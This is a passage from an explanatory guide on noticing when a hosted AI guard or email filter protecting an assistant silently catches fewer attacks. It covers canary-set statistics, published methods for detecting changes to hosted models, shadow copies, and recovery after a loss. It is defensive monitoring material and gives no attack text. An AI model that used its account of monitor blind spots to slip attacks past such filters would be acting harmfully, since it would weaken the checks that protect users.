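The shop therefore needs about 150 examples, though the formula slightly underestimates the number needed at this size. By an exact calculation, an alarm that goes off at 13 misses out of 150 would detect the fall about 75% of the time. With 200 examples and an alarm at 16 misses, the chance of detection rises to about 86%, and the chance of a false alarm is about 4%.

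Detecting a smaller fall takes many more examples, about 3,100 for a drop from 95% to 94%. The formula applies when the old rate is known exactly. If the shop has only estimated that rate from a sample, it needs about 340 examples before the change and 340 after to detect the fall from 95% to 90%.

Repeating the test adds false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three a year even if the guard never changed. Since fresh attacks are also scarce, the shop should replay the canary set often and save the larger test for when it has reason to suspect that the guard is catching fewer attacks.

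### Research on hosted models

Researchers have developed cheaper ways to tell whether a hosted model has changed. An early and widely cited study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so the study didn't have to detect a hidden change. On a task that asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

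The June version of GPT-4 labeled almost all of the numbers composite. Half of them were prime, so it scored about as well as a program that always answers "composite".

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for changes that a provider doesn't announce. An auditor collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example from different months. The test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers match better within each set than between the sets, the model has probably changed. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published models. Each audit cost less than a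 dollar.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much weaker at detecting compression in smaller models, where its power stayed below 20%. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce a false result, so a positive test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model.

A cheaper method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and requested a single token in reply. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, two declined to give details and two didn't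 answer.

In one suspected change, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial tokenizer change, as the researchers conclude. This suggests that an outside observer can sometimes detect the kind of revision that concerns the shop. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

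Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most probable token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied, small variations in the calculation can lead the model to choose either one. The researchers call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then chooses the same token every time.

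One border input isn't enough, because if the two tokens are equally likely, three replies from an unchanged model will all match by chance 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, of the time. With five independent prompts, the replies to every prompt would match in only about one in 1,000 checks. Using five prompts with three replies each, the researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which a different model had replaced the one users requested.

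The table compares the methods. ROC-AUC measures how well each one separates changed models from unchanged ones. The figures come from two versions of a benchmark of mostly small changes, so minor differences between the figures mean little.

| Method | What the service must return | Cost of hourly checks for a year | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Generated text | $146 | 0.67 |
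| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | One token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

All three can show that a model changed, but not whether it now catches fewer attacks.

### When a guard returns only a label

Log-probability tracking can't be used on a guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". Model equality testing could compare the labels, but a single word carries much less information than a paragraph. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a local copy of the model for comparison, so it can't test a closed service.

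Border inputs could work if the guard sometimes labels identical requests differently. The operator would look for messages labeled "safe" on some tries and "unsafe" on others. This is an inference from how the method works. The approach would fail for a fully deterministic guard, and the nearest substitute would then be the canaries close to the threshold.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) describe a method in *Did the Model Change?* that fits the problem better because it is designed for classifiers. They sent the same data to commercial speech, emotion and sentiment services in 2020 and 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of 36 cases, sometimes for the worse. Because the data stayed the same, the services must have changed.

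The MASA method estimates how often the service confuses each label with another, which for a guard means its rates of misses and false alarms. It groups examples by true label and difficulty, then sends more queries from the groups where the answers vary most. If a guard catches 99% of the easy attacks and 70% of the hard ones, and the groups are the same size, MASA's formula would assign about 82% of the queries to the hard group. In tests on real services, MASA needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision. The shop would have to label its examples first, but it would not need scores from the guard.

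A simpler approach is to rescore a fixed set of texts and compare the label counts. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues did this with Perspective API, a hosted toxicity classifier, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They resubmitted about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number above the usual threshold for "toxic" fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. The provider had told users that scores might change unannounced. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set and rescoring older results whenever the control set's scores change.

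Perspective API will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Operators who still rely on it should save its scores on a control set before then, because afterwards they won't be able to run the old classifier alongside its replacement.

Saved results can also help date a version. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent an older OpenAI moderation model the same inputs as an earlier study in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Their results matched the earlier study's, so they dated the model to July 2024. Their monitoring system now sends a fixed collection of Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's current moderation service every week. It also prompts chat models to repeat the pages and counts refusals.

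A monitor can become unreliable for the same reasons as a filter. Dai and colleagues recognize many refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which they collected from each model's first replies. If a model starts refusing in different words, the measured refusal rate will fall even though the model refuses as often as before. In August 2025 they began shortening and resending texts that a model had refused as too long, which could lower the rate without any change by the provider. The shop should record the version of its monitoring code with the results.

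### Why block rates mislead

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a day, of which 100 are attacks. The filter catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,900, so it blocks 194 emails in total. If its catch rate drops to 90%, it blocks 189. The daily total would vary by about 14 by chance, so nobody looking at a chart of it would notice the drop.

A change in traffic can make a worse filter look stricter. If attacks double to 200 a day while the catch rate drops to 90%, the filter blocks 180 attacks and 98 harmless emails. The total blocked rises from 194 to 278, although 20 attacks get through instead of five. Honest customers' emails can also raise the total, for example if a popular writing tool starts adding invisible characters to them.

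Separating the rates by language and format makes some faults easier to see. A jump in the rate for HTML emails but not for plain text suggests a problem in a parser, and a jump only for Maldivian suggests one in the tokenizer or Unicode data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, likewise recommends watching how sensitive a moderation system is to each category of content. But rates for small groups are noisy, and a jump may also come from an attacker who prefers one language or format. A change to the program that identifies the language can also move emails between groups without affecting the filter.

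### Running a shadow copy

A shadow copy is a complete copy of the filter that stays on the old version, receives the same live emails, and records verdicts without acting on them. It helps separate changes in traffic from changes in the defense. An upgrade test compares versions on stored messages, while a shadow copy also covers messages that nobody thought to include in the test.

On the day attacks doubled, the shadow copy would still have caught 95% of them. It would have flagged 288 emails (190 attacks and 98 harmless ones), ten more than the live filter's 278. Both copies received the same emails, so that difference comes from the filter, and the rest of the rise comes from the traffic. An employee can read the emails the copies disagree on. If both totals had changed by the same amount, the shop would look for the cause in its mail.

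The comparison works only if the shadow copy has its own libraries and data files. If both copies use the operating system's ICU, an update will change both. The shadow copy's older software may also contain known security flaws, so it should run without network access and with a time limit on each message. The shop can reduce the processing load by sending it only a sample of emails, although this makes rare differences harder to find. After a few weeks with no new differences, the shop can move the shadow copy to the version now in use, ready for the next upgrade.

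The provider of a hosted guard decides whether a shadow copy is possible. *Silent Updates* asks, among other questions, whether a provider keeps old and new versions available at the same time during a transition. If the provider doesn't, the shop has only its saved canary results, which can show that known messages get different verdicts but can't separate the causes of a shift in live traffic.

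### Responding to a confirmed loss

Once the shop confirms that its filter is missing messages it used to catch, rolling back is usually the fastest remedy. The shop should restore everything that changed together, such as the guard's model files, tokenizer and library. Stored data must match the restored version, so if the shop goes back to older Unicode tables, it also needs the skeletons built from them.

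Rolling back is a poor choice if the upgrade fixed a security flaw, as Python's update to html.parser did. The shop could keep that update and add a temporary rule that holds any email ending in an unfinished tag, which the new parser discards. If a hosted guard offers no older version, a temporary rule or human review may be the only option. The shop should test the rule on ordinary emails first and give it an end date, as with a pin.

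Next, the shop has to find the messages that got through. The version logged with each verdict shows when the fault began and which servers had it. Suppose it lasted nine days and affected all 90,000 emails received in that time. The shop runs the stored originals through the repaired filter and selects those it blocks but the faulty filter passed. This leaves out most ordinary false alarms, because both versions block them. For each real attack, an employee checks what the assistant did in response, including any replies it sent and customer records it opened. If the upgrade also caused new false alarms, the shop should release those emails and answer the customers.

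The shop then adds a harmless version of the failure to its canary set and reports the problem upstream. A good report contains the shortest harmless example, the versions involved, and the expected and actual results. If someone could use the flaw against other companies, the shop should send the report to the project's private security contact before making it public.

Upstream maintainers act on such reports. The Unicode Consortium's November list includes nine new groups of confusable characters that a member of the public suggested in late September. They are due in "a future version of the standard", so an operator who needs them now has to add them by hand and keep those entries until the filter has the updated tables.
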